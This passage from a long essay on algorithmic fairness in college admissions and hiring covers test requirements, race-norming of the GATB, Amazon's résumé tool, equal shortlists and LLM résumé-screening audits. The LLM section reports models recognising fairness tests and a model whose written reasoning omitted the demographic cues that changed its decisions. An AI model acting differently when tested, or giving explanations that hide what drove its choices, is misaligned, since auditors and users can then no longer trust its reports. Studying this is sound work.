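When only some instructors marked B down, grades have a precision of 4 in A and 1 in B, and the test has a precision of 2 in both. The left side is (4 × 7) / (1 × 4) = 7 and the right side is 1, so dropping the test hurts B. With 1,000 applicants from each group and 264 places, the college admits 124 people from B with the test and 104 without it. Dropping the test also lowers the average true skill of the whole class from 1.45 to 1.31.

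Now suppose that some people in B cannot take the test. Garg and colleagues proved that there is a tipping point: dropping the test raises B's share if access in B is below a certain level, and lowers it otherwise. Average skill in each group has a tipping point too. In the running example, with full access in A, the results are:

| Share of B able to take the test | Students admitted from B after the test is dropped | Average skill of the class |
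|---|---|---|
| Above 72% | Fewer | Lower |
| Between 42% and 72% | More | Lower |
| Below 42% | More | Higher |

In the last row, the college gains even though it discards information, because it can now consider strong applicants from B who previously could not apply.

Whether real students take a test depends partly on their grades, because someone with excellent grades has more reason to pay for it than someone with poor ones. Garg and colleagues therefore ran the simulation with the Texas estimates in two ways, once with access unrelated to skill and once with students who take the test only if their chances of admission justify the cost. Each simulated college had 10,000 applicants, half of them from poorer schools, and 1,000 places. All applicants from better-off schools took the test, but only 40% of those from poorer schools did.

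| Other information the college has | Who takes the test in the poorer group | Average college grades: with test, without | Poorer group's share of places: with test, without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class rank | Students with good enough chances | 3.42, 3.33 | 40.8%, 35.7% |
| Class rank | A random 40% | 3.38, 3.33 | 23.7%, 35.7% |
| First-year college grades | Students with good enough chances | 3.76, 3.74 | 52.5%, 52.4% |
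| First-year college grades | A random 40% | 3.66, 3.74 | 29.4%, 52.4% |

At the same 40% access, dropping the test can lower or raise the poorer group's share, depending on which students skip it. If those students had little chance of admission anyway, dropping the test lowers the group's share by about 5 points. If they are a random selection, it raises the share by 12 points. A college that can see first-year university grades, as it might for transfer applicants, loses almost nothing by dropping the test in one case and gains on both counts in the other.

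The figures illustrate the argument and are not a forecast for Texas, because the students enrolled three decades ago and nearly all of those in the records had a test score, so the researchers had to invent the barriers. The 40% has some basis. In California, students from the poorest two-fifths of families were 38% as likely to take the SAT as those from the richest two-fifths. Nobody knows how many of the missing students would have done well, but Garg and colleagues cite a study by Joshua Hyman (2016) which suggests that the number is large. For every ten poor students who scored well enough for college on the SAT or its main rival, the ACT, Hyman found another five who would have done so but took neither test.

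Those five students' experience supports offering free tests during the school day, as several states now do, at least as much as it supports dropping the test requirement. Free tests improve access, and colleges still see the scores.

A college's best policy also depends on its rivals. In a two-college version of the model, if only the more popular college requires the test, some good students skip it and settle for a safe place at the other. Some weaker students have no safe place, so they take the test in the hope of getting in. The more popular college can end up with the less skilled class. When tests are expensive, the less popular college gains by dropping the requirement. The more popular one may then have to drop it too, even though it would have had the strongest class if both had kept the test.

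Abandoning tests also gives more influence to the remaining features, which have faults too. Garg and colleagues review research that found that application essays are more closely related to family income than SAT scores are, and that referees write weaker letters for women. They also cite an estimate by Emilio Borghesan (2022) that banning the SAT would slightly increase the number of low-income students who enrol and hardly change the number from underrepresented minorities.

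### Optional tests and their return

Most American colleges that stopped requiring test scores during the pandemic let applicants choose whether to send them. Sacerdote, Staiger and Tine (2025) describe a problem this created at Dartmouth College in *How Test Optional Policies in College Admissions Disproportionately Harm High Achieving Applicants from Disadvantaged Backgrounds*. Dartmouth reads scores in context, so a score below its usual average can help an applicant from a struggling school. Many such applicants did not realise this and withheld their scores. Among high-scoring disadvantaged applicants, those who sent their scores had a 10.2% chance of admission, compared with 2.9% for those who did not.

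The applicants chose whether to send scores, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. Still, the result shows that reading features in context works only if applicants know that the college does it.

The University of Texas at Austin gave a different reason when it restored its testing requirement in 2024. Among students who entered in 2023, those who had asked the university to consider their scores earned first-semester grades 0.86 points higher than the others, after adjustment for class rank and other factors. Their median SAT score was 1420, compared with 1160 for the rest. The gap in grades is therefore mainly evidence that scores carry information that class rank does not, and it doesn't measure how many able students the requirement will deter.

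MIT had brought its requirement back in 2022, arguing that scores help it identify disadvantaged students who lack access to advanced courses. Dartmouth, Brown, Harvard and Caltech followed in 2024, and Princeton announced in 2025 that it would do the same. These colleges are a special case because most of their applicants take the tests anyway and have very similar high school grades. In the model, a test requirement therefore gives these colleges much more information and reduces access less. The University of California, which admits far more students, stopped considering scores altogether, although its task force had found them informative.

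### Taking race out of the model

After the Supreme Court ruled against race-conscious admissions in 2023, American colleges had to remove race from any model that helped them sort applications. Lee, Harvey and colleagues (2024) simulated this change in *Ending Affirmative Action Harms Diversity Without Improving Academic Merit*, using a ranking model and real applications to a selective university. Removing race made the top-ranked group less diverse and hardly improved its academic record.

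That agrees in part with the 2018 experiment by Kleinberg and his co-authors, in which a model that used race ranked Black applicants more accurately. But the 2018 models predicted college grades, while Lee and colleagues judged merit by what was already in the application, such as test scores. Their result therefore cannot show whether the race-blind ranking picked people who would later do better or worse.

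They also found that much of any ranking was arbitrary. When they retrained the model on different samples of past applications, at most 9% of applicants ranked in the top fifth every time. Removing race from the model made the ranking more arbitrary for most applicants. For people near the cut-off, chance differences in the training data could matter as much as the policy on race.

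## What does the evidence from hiring show?

Researchers who study hiring struggle to tell whether bias comes from the screening method or from the measure of job performance, because an employer often has only a supervisor's opinion of each worker, whereas a college can check its predictions against grades from many instructors.

### Separate percentiles for each group

In the 1980s the US Employment Service, a federal agency that supported state job offices, adjusted applicants' test scores by race. Its General Aptitude Test Battery (GATB) measured cognitive, perceptual and motor skills. According to Gottfredson (1994) in *The Science and Politics of Race-Norming*, the agency had concluded by 1980 that the test was useful for almost every job. But Black applicants scored about one standard deviation below white applicants on average, and the agency feared that the resulting gap in hiring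 would deter employers from using the test.

The job offices therefore changed the scoring. They combined each applicant's results into a score for a family of similar jobs, then converted that score into a percentile within the applicant's own group (Black, Hispanic or other). They sent employers the applicants with the highest percentiles.

A National Research Council committee reviewed the system in 1989. *Recommendations for Referral and Score Reporting*, a chapter of its report, gives the example of a Black applicant with a raw score of 283 and a white applicant with 327, who both received a 70. Employers saw the 70, but not the applicant's group or the size of the adjustment. An employer that interviewed everyone above 70 was using a group-specific threshold, perhaps without realising it. The order of applicants within each group stayed the same.

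### How well did the test predict?

The committee reanalysed 72 studies that each covered at least 50 Black and 50 nonminority workers. The outcome was nearly always a supervisor's rating. *Differential Validity and Differential Prediction*, another chapter of the National Academies' report, gives the average correlation between test scores and ratings as 0.19 for nonminority workers and 0.12 for Black workers. In a quarter of the studies, the correlation for Black workers was 0.03 or less.

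If an employer takes the top fifth of each group and scores follow a normal distribution, a correlation of 0.19 between scores and ratings means the people selected would earn ratings averaging 0.27 standard deviations above their group's average. With a correlation of 0.12, the gain is 0.17 standard deviations. Percentile scoring increased the number of Black applicants whom the offices referred, but it couldn't improve the choice among them.

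The regression test described earlier found significantly different slopes in only 2 of the 72 studies. However, the slope was steeper for nonminority workers in 47 of the 72, and the average difference was too large to attribute to chance. Most of the samples were too small to detect the difference, as in Rotundo and Sackett's later comparison.

Significant differences in intercepts were more common, appearing in 26 of the remaining 70 studies. In 25 of those 26, Black workers received lower ratings than nonminority workers with the same test score, so a single prediction line for everyone tended to overpredict Black workers' ratings. The typical error was 0.13 standard deviations for a Black worker with an average score for the group, and 0.18 for one who scored a standard deviation higher.

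### Were the supervisors fair?

Slightly harsh ratings could fully explain an overprediction of only 0.13 standard deviations. The committee looked for evidence of such harshness in Kraiger and Ford's 1985 review of 74 studies. White supervisors rated the average white worker above 64% of Black workers, while Black supervisors rated the average Black worker above 67% of white workers. Only 14 of the studies included Black supervisors, and the Black and white supervisors may have rated different workers. The results suggest that supervisors favour their own race, but they cannot show whose ratings were more accurate.

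In 1986, Ford and colleagues compared supervisors' ratings with more objective measures of performance in 53 studies. The correlation between race and performance was almost the same for both, 0.20 for ratings and 0.21 for objective measures, so they concluded that supervisors' bias alone could not explain the racial gap in ratings. But for direct performance, such as units produced, accidents and customer complaints, the correlation was 0.22 in the ratings and 0.16 in the objective measures, so supervisors may have exaggerated that gap. For cognitive performance, it was 0.23 in the ratings and 0.34 in the objective measures.

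Later research did not resolve the question of the supervisor's race. McKay and McDaniel (2006) reviewed racial differences in job performance again, but too few studies had Black raters for them to repeat that part of the analysis.

Biased ratings are a less convincing explanation for the test's lower correlation among Black workers. If some supervisors were harsh and others fair, the ratings would be noisier, which would lower the correlation but leave the slope unchanged, unless the harsh supervisors were hardest on workers with high test scores. The committee also found flatter slopes, which are consistent with the test being less informative about Black workers. The remedy in that case is a smaller feature weight or additional information, and percentile scoring provides neither.

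### The case for adjusting the scores

The committee accepted that the test did not systematically underpredict Black workers' performance. It still defended adjustment, arguing that good workers should have the same chance of referral whatever their race, which amounts to equal opportunity.

A weak test violates this criterion whenever the groups' average scores differ. Let r be the correlation between test score and performance, and m the gap between the groups' average scores, with everything measured in standard deviations. If one line predicts performance for everyone, the gap in average performance is only r × m. Among people who perform equally well, the gap in test scores is

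m − r × (r × m) = (1 − r²) × m

With r = 0.3 and m = 1, the groups differ by 1 on the test and by 0.3 in performance, and equally good workers from the two groups still differ by 0.91 on the test, on average. *Personnel Selection, Placement, and Classification*, a Portland State University course outline, gives similar figures for the actual Black–white gaps, about 1 standard deviation on cognitive tests and 0.3 to 0.4 in job performance.

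The committee proposed either adding (1 − r²) × m to each minority applicant's score or keeping the percentiles, which in effect add m. If employers took 20% of majority applicants, ranking everyone by raw score would refer 4% of minority applicants and percentile scoring would refer 20%. The committee estimated that the loss of accuracy would be small, with the correlation between the score and performance falling from 0.22 to 0.20. Under less favourable assumptions, in which the test overpredicts Black workers' performance, it would fall from 0.23 to 0.18.

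The dispute is clearest in a study of 91 white and 45 Black carpenters, whom the committee divided into good and poor workers by their ratings. The last column gives Gottfredson's estimate of the results if the Black carpenters' scores rose enough to give good workers of both races about the same chance of passing.

| | White | Black, raw scores | Black, adjusted scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good workers who pass | 60 of 71 (85%) | 8 of 16 (50%) | 14 of 16 (88%) |
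| Poor workers who pass | 9 of 20 (45%) | 5 of 29 (17%) | 17 of 29 (59%) |
| Good workers among those who pass | 87% | 62% | 45% |

With raw scores, a good Black carpenter has a much lower chance of passing than a good white one. After the adjustment, their chances are about equal, but fewer than half of the Black carpenters who pass are good workers. The conflict between criteria derived in the first section is large here because the base rates, 78% and 36%, are far apart. Those rates come from supervisors' ratings, so the conflict would be exaggerated if supervisors rated Black carpenters too harshly.

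Gottfredson argued that the committee had presented a political preference as a scientific finding. She pointed out that a weak test wrongly rejects good workers with low scores whatever their race, yet the adjustment helped only Black and Hispanic applicants. Among these applicants, it mostly helped those with higher scores, and many of the good workers with low scores whom the committee had cited to justify it would still be rejected. She also cited research suggesting that the committee had underestimated the test's validity. That criticism matters less for the size of the adjustment, since even a correlation of 0.5 would reduce it only from 0.91 to 0.75.

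Percentile scoring offset the way a weak test magnifies a difference in average performance. It did not correct a known distortion, because nobody had shown that discrimination lowered every Black applicant's GATB score by a fixed amount. Such scoring can equalize good workers' chances across groups, but only a better test or more information can find the good workers whom the GATB missed. Congress ended the experiment in 1991 by banning such adjustments.

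### Amazon's résumé tool

Amazon tried to automate résumé screening between 2014 and about the start of 2017. The account of what went wrong comes from five people who spoke anonymously to Dastin (2018), a Reuters reporter whose story Arab News carried as *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (2018). Amazon declined to comment.

The company built 500 models for different jobs and locations, and trained them on résumés it had received over ten years, mostly from men. The models recognised about 50,000 terms. They gave little weight to skills that most applicants listed, such as programming languages, and favoured verbs more common on male engineers' résumés, such as "executed" and "captured". They marked down résumés containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and graduates of two women's colleges.

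The bias could have entered through both the sample and the label. Few of the résumés came from women, and the models seem to have learned to find people who resembled past candidates rather than people who would do the job well. Goodman argues in *Why Amazon's Automated Hiring Tool Discriminated Against Women*, an article for the American Civil Liberties Union, that looking for this resemblance is virtually guaranteed to reproduce the existing workforce. Missing features might also explain the penalty on the word "women's", as an earlier section noted.

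Amazon responded by making its models neutral towards the terms it had found. This changed a few feature weights but left the label and the sample unchanged, so the models could still use thousands of other words that men and women use at different rates. A lower cut-off for women would not have been enough either, because the models penalised women who mentioned a women's club or college, which changed the order among female applicants.

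A better label, such as performance on the job, would have addressed the cause more directly. It might not have saved the project, because the models also recommended unqualified people for all kinds of jobs. Amazon's recruiters looked at the recommendations but never relied on them alone. The report gives no count of the women who lost an interview because of them.

### What happens after an equal shortlist?

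Some technology companies try to hire more women by putting equal numbers of men and women on the shortlist. If fewer women apply, this requires a lower cut-off for them. A manager then chooses from the shortlist without a quota. In *Algorithmic Hiring and Diversity*, Parasurama and Ipeirotis (2025) studied how much of the increase in women on the shortlist carries over to the people hired.

Suppose 700 men and 300 women apply for ten jobs, their abilities have the same distribution, and a manager hires from an algorithm's shortlist of 50 men and 50 women. If the manager ranks applicants exactly as the algorithm does, the hires will be the algorithm's ten highest-scoring applicants, on average seven men and three women. Making the shortlist equal doesn't change this, because the women it adds all rank below those ten. If the manager's judgments are unrelated to the algorithm's, the added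 women are as likely to be hired as anyone else on the shortlist, and on average half of the hires are women. Parasurama and Ipeirotis proved that between these extremes, the share of women hired falls as the correlation between the two sets of judgments rises.

The researchers estimated the correlation from the records of eight US technology companies, with about 799,000 applicants for 3,608 jobs. The records contained only decisions, so they trained one model to predict who passed the initial screening and another to predict whom managers advanced after a first interview. Both models took the résumé and the job description as input. Managers' decisions existed only for people who had passed the screening, so in training the second model, the researchers gave more weight to those who had been unlikely to pass.

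The average correlation between the two models' scores was 0.43. It was 0.49 in finance and 0.45 in engineering, but 0.35 in legal and public relations work, perhaps because a résumé reveals technical skills more clearly than social ones. The researchers then simulated equal shortlists for jobs with more male than female applicants:

| Jobs | Women among applicants | Women on the shortlist | Women among finalists |
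|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering and technical | 23% | 50% | 36% |
| Legal and public relations | 35% | 50% | 44% |
| All | 31% | 50% | 41% |

The drop from 50% to 41% occurs even though the simulated managers treat men and women alike. A company that saw such a drop could wrongly conclude that its managers were prejudiced. Real managers might change their behaviour if they knew about the policy, which the simulation does not allow for. Two models given the same résumé also cannot capture everything a manager learns in an interview, so the true correlation could be different.

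In these companies, the shortage of women began before screening because fewer women than men applied. The screening data showed no penalty against women that a group-specific threshold could correct. Women passed at a higher rate than men, so a rule requiring equal rates would have reduced their share of the shortlist. An equal shortlist can still serve a company that wants more women, but it compensates for the make-up of the applicant pool rather than correcting a biased score.

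The choice of label affects how well that compensation works. Training the algorithm on managers' past decisions makes its judgments as similar to theirs as possible, which weakens the effect of an equal shortlist. Parasurama and Ipeirotis suggest choosing equal numbers of men and women whom managers are likely to rate similarly. In their simulations, this rule led to more women being hired than any of the six others they tried, with little loss of quality. However, they had no performance records, so they had to generate the quality scores themselves.

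### Language models that read résumés

An employer can now ask a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, to judge a résumé without training it on the employer's own records. The model's behaviour comes from the text its developer trained it on and from post-training, the later stage in which the developer shapes how it responds. Researchers usually test for bias by giving a model the same application under different names, so any systematic difference in its judgments must be due to the name.

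Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, ran this test on 14 models, with 24,024 pairs of applications for each. GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, recommended interviews for applicants with white-sounding names 2.12 percentage points more often than for those with Black-sounding names, a larger gap than the 1.6 points in a field experiment with large American employers. Of the 13 models from 2024 or later, nine significantly favoured Black-sounding names, by up to 3.01 points, and four showed no clear gap. Most of these newer models also favoured women.

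Gao and colleagues suspect that changes in post-training reversed the gap, but they did not test this. *Monocultural Biases* (2026) compared models before and after post-training, and its results support the general idea that post-training matters. When the models rated applicants from 1 to 10, post-training shifted their age bias by an average of 0.075 points and made different models' biases more alike. The share of cases that ended in exclusion across the models rose from under 1% to between 47% and 55%, depending on the applicant's demographic profile. Most of that rise affected every group, but the remaining difference of 8 percentage points matters if many employers use similar models, because an applicant rejected by one employer cannot count on a different judgment from the next.

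Newer models may have smaller gaps. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, tested five newer models on hiring, lending and medical triage. None of their 36 planned comparisons between groups showed a significant difference after correction for multiple tests. In hiring, the gap in yes-or-no decisions between Black and white names was 0.2 points, and the margin of error ruled out gaps much above half a point. Being first on a list helped a candidate about as much as any demographic difference they measured.

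The researchers also found a weakness in the usual test, which presents identical applications side by side under different names. The models ranked these applications equal every time and, when asked, usually identified the exercise as a test of fairness or bias. The researchers therefore relied on rankings that mixed stronger and weaker candidates, which the models rarely identified as tests. For hiring, these rankings ruled out a penalty as large as the one reported in an earlier study of charitable aid.

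### Do prompts or internal edits remove the gap?

The simplest remedy is to tell the model not to discriminate. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, found that such instructions nearly eliminated racial and gender gaps in simple tests. The gaps returned when the researchers added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, location and culture, or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. The gaps reached 12 percentage points and consistently favoured Black and female applicants. Vohra and Ravikiran used short prompts without such details, so their results do not show that newer models would pass this harder test.

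Reading the model's explanations did not reveal the bias. In one test, Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 résumés when only the applicant's apparent race or gender changed, but its written reasoning for those résumés never mentioned either.

Karvonen and Marks then edited the models' internal calculations. A language model represents text as long lists of numbers, and the researchers compared the average lists for texts that signalled different races or genders. The difference between the averages gives a direction u, and b is the midpoint between the two groups along it. The edit replaces each list v with

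v − (v · u − b) × u

where v · u measures how far v lies along that direction. Every applicant ends up at the midpoint, and the rest of the list stays the same. Across four models with publicly available weights, this reduced the gaps to under 2.5 points, and usually to under 1. Scores on a general knowledge test fell by between 0.1 and 3.7 points. An employer that can use a model only through its developer's service cannot normally make this edit.

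Removing names is easier but less effective. Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026), in *Small Changes, Big Impact*, gave 18 models anonymised résumés written for Singapore. The models could infer ethnicity from the languages an applicant spoke and gender from hobbies and activities, and they favoured résumés with signs of Chinese and white men. Asking the models for an explanation may have increased the bias. In the American tests, the recent models mostly showed the opposite bias, so an employer cannot assume it knows which group needs help. Karvonen and Marks's edit reduced gaps when résumés mentioned a historically Black college, although it used directions learned from a separate set of texts.

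This kind of edit suits a model whose output changes with group membership when nothing else differs. It would not help students whose instructors marked them down, and it might even interfere with separate feature weights, which require the model to know the applicant's group.

### Looking for the source first

None of these studies of language models traces a gap back to past discrimination and then chooses a remedy to match. Yu, Park and Moon (2026), in *PopResume*, come closest, by separating the routes through which group membership affects a model's score:

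total effect = direct effect + effect through qualifications + effect through proxies

Qualifications here are education and work experience, and the proxies are name and address. Suppose a model scores women 3 points lower because they have less experience and 3 points higher because of their names. The two effects cancel out, so an audit that compared only average scores would detect neither.

Tests that swap names on identical résumés cannot measure bias that operates through qualifications, because they hold qualifications fixed. Yu and colleagues therefore used US population surveys to build about 60,800 résumés in which education, experience, names and addresses vary together roughly as they do among real workers. They tested eight models on these résumés and found five patterns of discrimination that overall comparisons missed.

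Separating a hiring gap that comes through proxies from one that comes through qualifications can guide the choice of remedy. If the gap comes through proxies, an employer could hide names and addresses or edit the model. The method treats a gap that comes through qualifications as potentially legitimate, so the employer would still have to check separately whether those qualifications understate the group's skills.

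## Should the remedy depend on where a disadvantage came from?

Maria and Lena apply for the same job, and both have recorded grades of 1.0 on the scale of the running example. Maria's instructors took 0.5 off the grades of everyone in her group. Lena's instructors marked fairly, but her group's schools received less than their fair share of money, and everyone in the group learned 0.5 less than they would have elsewhere. As in the earlier comparison of these two histories, an employer that knows them but has only grades would make the following predictions:

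| | Maria | Lena |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded grades | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Predicted skill | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| Predicted skill without the injustice | 1.2 | 1.2 |

With a cut-off of 1.0 on predicted skill, the employer selects Maria and rejects Lena. Correcting Maria's grades makes the prediction of her skill more accurate. The prediction for Lena is already as accurate as her grades allow, so a lower cut-off for her group would compensate for an injustice without correcting an error. Hellman (2020), in *Big Data and Compounding Injustice*, calls Maria's case accuracy-affecting injustice and Lena's nonaccuracy-affecting injustice. She expects cases like Lena's to matter more as institutions improve their data, because better data can remove only the accuracy-affecting kind.

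An employer can't tell the two cases apart from selection rates, because a common cut-off on recorded grades leaves the same gap between A and either group. In *Algorithmic Fairness Criteria as Evidence*, Fleisher argues that meeting or failing a criterion such as demographic parity is only evidence about fairness, and that the strength of this evidence depends on what people know about the case. Someone who knows about Maria's instructors can treat the gap as evidence that the employer is misjudging her group, but someone who knows about Lena's schools can't draw the same conclusion about hers. Fleisher's account therefore gives an employer reason to investigate a gap before training a model to remove it. Because the account is only about evidence, it can't settle what the employer owes Lena once everyone agrees on the facts.

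### Is a bad school like a bad measurement?

*On the Moral Justification of Statistical Parity* (Hertweck, Heitz and Loi, 2021) examines a 2016 framework by Sorelle Friedler and two co-authors, in which the choice of fairness criterion depends on two beliefs. The first, which Friedler and her co-authors call "what you see is what you get", is that measurements reflect people's abilities about equally well in every group. The second, "we're all equal", is that the groups have equal underlying ability. Under this framework, an employer should impose demographic parity if it distrusts its measurements and believes the groups are equal. If it trusts its measurements, it should treat people with similar results similarly, even if this leaves a gap between groups.

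Maria's group should therefore get a lower cut-off on recorded grades. The answer for Lena's group depends on what "equal underneath" means, because the group has less skill now but would have had as much as group A with equally good schools. Friedler and her colleagues define equality in terms of present abilities. They say it could also mean equal innate potential, but they don't separate the two because the mathematics is the same. Hertweck and colleagues reply that the moral question depends on that difference. They distinguish measurement bias from "life's bias", which creates a gap between people's potential and the abilities they develop.

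The reason for helping Maria may also apply to Lena. Maria did not choose her instructors and Lena did not choose her school, so if people should not lose opportunities over things they aren't responsible for, both have a claim. This suggests requiring demographic parity if and only if the groups have equal potential and the gap comes from measurement bias or from life's bias that is unjust.

Applying the rule requires a theory of justice. Luck egalitarians consider an inequality unjust if the people affected are not responsible for it. John Rawls accepted some inequalities that come from natural talent, as long as social class plays no part in them and the worst-off benefit. Others see no injustice when children in one culture do better because their parents read them more bedtime stories, although no child is responsible for that. Lena's case is easier, since both Rawls and the luck egalitarians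 would object to schools that give children in one group a worse start.

Hertweck and colleagues eventually reject the rule themselves, using two counterexamples. In one, discrimination forces mothers in one group to live near polluting factories, so their babies more often develop a severe disorder. A treatment before birth prevents the disorder but causes recurrent migraines, and a perfect test shows which babies need it. The rule calls for treating equal shares of both groups, but that would leave some babies who need the treatment without it or give migraines to others who don't need it, and nobody would be better off.

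In the other example, one group lives mostly in a crowded city and the other mostly in the suburbs. During a flood, rescue drones save the most people if they go to the city rather than the suburbs, but people in the city are then ten times as likely to survive as people in the suburbs. No injustice led the groups to live apart, yet Hertweck and colleagues think fairness requires moving some way towards equal chances of rescue. They admit this example is less conclusive.

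The medical example applies less well to hiring, because Lena would usually benefit from the job even if other applicants are more skilled. It applies more directly to a college whose courses are so demanding that an underprepared student would fail. Hertweck and colleagues conclude that the choice of criterion should depend on both what caused the gap and whom the decisions help or harm.

### Does rejecting Lena make an old injustice worse?

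Hellman discusses an applicant much like Lena, whose underfunded school left her without the skills that employers want. The employer did not cause this injustice, but it chooses its hiring criteria and how much each one counts. In Hellman's view, the employer compounds the injustice if it bases its decision on the injustice or its immediate effects and thereby adds to the harm. A life insurer does the same if it charges victims of domestic abuse more because they are more likely to die.

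Hellman claims only that compounding an injustice is a moral reason against a decision, which other reasons can outweigh. She accepts that it may matter only at the margins, for applicants slightly less qualified than their competitors. The principle therefore supports a somewhat lower cut-off for Lena's group, but it does not settle whether a predicted skill of 0.7 is close enough to 1.0. The employer needs good grounds for believing that injustice produced the gap, not proof, and the moral reason is stronger the more likely it is that injustice was the cause.

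Hellman also recommends looking for features that predict equally well but are less affected by past injustice. Such features may be hard to find. In one of her examples, job discrimination has lowered Black applicants' salaries, so a lender uses credit history, health and marital status instead of salary. But the same discrimination may have affected those three features too.

Eidelson (2021), in *Patterned Inequality, Compounding Injustice, and Algorithmic Prediction*, doubts that compounding injustice is a separate wrong. He imagines a state that refuses a prisoner early release because a personality test shows a tendency to violence, which resulted from abuse he suffered as a child. The state would refuse anyone with the same result, whatever its cause. Eidelson thinks the state owes this prisoner what it owes others who are equally badly off, equally responsible for their situation and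 equally dangerous. By the same reasoning, an employer that rejects Lena for low skill is not using what happened at her school.

Eidelson offers two other explanations for the discomfort that Hellman's examples cause. First, we have reason not to add to the burdens of people who are badly off through no fault of their own, whether from injustice or bad luck. Second, an insurer that treats abuse as just another risk factor may seem to accept the abuse. Hellman replies that she still sees a distinct wrong, and that her intuitions and Eidelson's may simply differ.

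One way to test the disagreement is to compare Lena with an applicant who has the same grades and skill but who learned less because of a long childhood illness. If the two have equal claims, the injustice Lena suffered does not strengthen hers. Hellman's principle covers only Lena, but Hellman leaves open the possibility that compounding misfortune is wrong too. If it is equally wrong, an employer would not need to distinguish injustice from bad luck, and much of Hellman's disagreement with Eidelson about Lena would disappear.

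### Equity whatever the cause

Eidelson's own argument is based on the future effects of disadvantage. When disadvantage is correlated with race or sex, employers learn to treat group membership as a sign of low skill, and members of the group have less reason to acquire skills that employers will not expect them to have. Segregated social networks concentrate the effects, and stigma makes other people less willing to help. These harms would be just as serious if the pattern had arisen innocently, so an institution has reason to change it whatever its history.

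This reason holds however accurate the predictions are. An employer that knew exactly who would perform best would still reproduce the existing inequality, because disadvantage lowers actual performance. Eidelson adds that real predictions usually make the inequality worse. Future high performers from a disadvantaged group have less in common with other high performers, so a model is more likely to miss them. He agrees with Kleinberg and colleagues that a concern for equity should change the threshold, not the prediction.

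His argument also covers cases that Hellman's does not. An unnecessary height requirement excludes more women than men and adds to inequality between the sexes, even though no past wrong made women shorter. But the argument depends on a remedy's results. If a bank relaxed its lending criteria and many of the new borrowers lost their homes, the change could deepen the inequality it was meant to reduce.

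Even if history has no moral weight, the employer needs it to know what a remedy will cost. Suppose there are 1,000 applicants from A, 1,000 from one other group, and 180 places. If the other group is Maria's, equal selection rates cost nothing once the employer has accounted for the markdown, because the groups are equally skilled. If it is Lena's, the costs are as follows:

| Rule | Selected from A | Selected from Lena's group | Lowest predicted skill selected | Average true skill |
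|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest predicted skill | 133 | 47 | 1.0 in both groups | 1.43 |
| Equal selection rates | 90 | 90 | 1.2 in A, 0.7 in Lena's group | 1.36 |

The two arguments can also support helping different people. Eidelson's supports a lower cut-off for everyone in a disadvantaged group, including someone who went to an excellent school. Hellman's principle, but not Eidelson's argument, supports special help for a student from A who attended Lena's school. An employer that accepts Hellman's principle should therefore prefer to define the group by school, as many British contextual offers do.

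### Which kind of equal opportunity?

*Fairness as Equality of Opportunity* (Khan, Manis and Stoyanovich, 2021) connects fairness criteria to older ideas about fair competition. Formal equality of opportunity requires judging applicants on merit alone, ignoring traits such as sex or family status, and using tests that measure qualifications equally well in every group. Marking down Maria's grades violates the second requirement even if the employer never sees her group. Lena's rejection does not, because her grades measure her skill correctly.

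Khan and colleagues argue that the formal view ignores the unequal chances people had to build their qualifications before the competition, and that it lets winners use their new positions to get further ahead. Suppose a bank gives its female employees smaller portfolios and promotes them more slowly. Men will then win a formally fair contest for a senior post, and the original discrimination will look like a difference in merit. The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson calls this "discrimination laundering".

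Substantive equality of opportunity is meant to give people a fair chance to develop their abilities. The economist John Roemer's version compares each person only with others in the same circumstances. Lena's grades of 1.0 put her at the 91st percentile of her group, where the average is −0.5. Someone from group A would need grades of 1.5 to rank as high. An employer that selects the top 9% of each group would therefore take both. But if there is only one place, the method gives no way to choose between them.

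Computer scientists usually translate Rawls's view into demographic parity or equalized odds, assuming that talent and motivation are equally common in every group. Of the two, only demographic parity makes up for the skill that Lena's school failed to teach her, because equalized odds compares people who would perform equally well now.

In *Relative notions of fairness*, a chapter of their textbook, Barocas and colleagues match the criteria to moral views differently from Khan and colleagues. They link demographic parity to a broad view that society should let people of equal ability and ambition succeed equally, and equal error rates to a middle view that an employer or college should discount differences caused by past injustice. They describe both links as loose, and the disagreement suggests that accepting a doctrine of equal opportunity doesn't commit anyone to a particular formula.

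Khan and colleagues also resist judging people by the qualifications they would have had in a fairer world, because employers need workers who can do the job now. They suggest combining the two ideals. A law firm could set the minimum qualifications it needs, hold a lottery for interviews among everyone who meets them, and train the people it hires. If a predicted skill of 0.6 were enough to start, Lena would have the same chance of an interview as Maria.

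### What the positions recommend

For Maria, an employer can follow almost any of these views by repairing her grades or lowering her group's cut-off by the equivalent amount. For Lena, the recommendations differ from view to view. Few of the writers discuss feature weights or training data directly, so some entries in the table are inferred from their arguments.

| Position | Threshold for Lena's group | Feature weights and data |
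|---|---|---|
| Friedler and co-authors | Lower only if "equal" refers to potential | Keep measurements that are sound |
| Hertweck and colleagues | Lower if the gap is unjust and the effects on people support it | Separate biased measurement from real differences in skill |
| Hellman | Lower somewhat, unless stronger reasons oppose it | Seek equally predictive features that owe less to injustice |
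| Eidelson | Lower if this reduces inequality between groups | Keep the most accurate prediction |
| Formal equality of opportunity | Same standard of present skill for all | Exclude irrelevant features and make tests equally valid |
| Roemer | Select the top share within each set of circumstances | Record circumstances, such as the school attended |
| Fleisher | No automatic change because of a gap | Find out what the gap is evidence of |

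### The applicant who is passed over

Paul, an applicant from A, has a predicted skill of 1.1. He gets one of the 180 places if the employer selects by predicted skill. Under equal selection rates he loses it, while Lena gets a place with a predicted skill of 0.7. He can reasonably object that he is not responsible for Lena's schooling and would probably do the job better. He would have no such complaint about Maria, whose predicted skill of 1.2 is higher than his.

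Barocas and colleagues explain the disagreement using Roemer's question of when the competition starts. Someone who thinks Paul and Lena have been competing fairly since childhood will find Paul's complaint strong, but someone who thinks fair competition begins only after school will reply that part of his lead comes from an advantage he did not earn. Paul's complaint is therefore weaker in college admissions than in hiring for a senior job, where applicants have had years to show what they can do.

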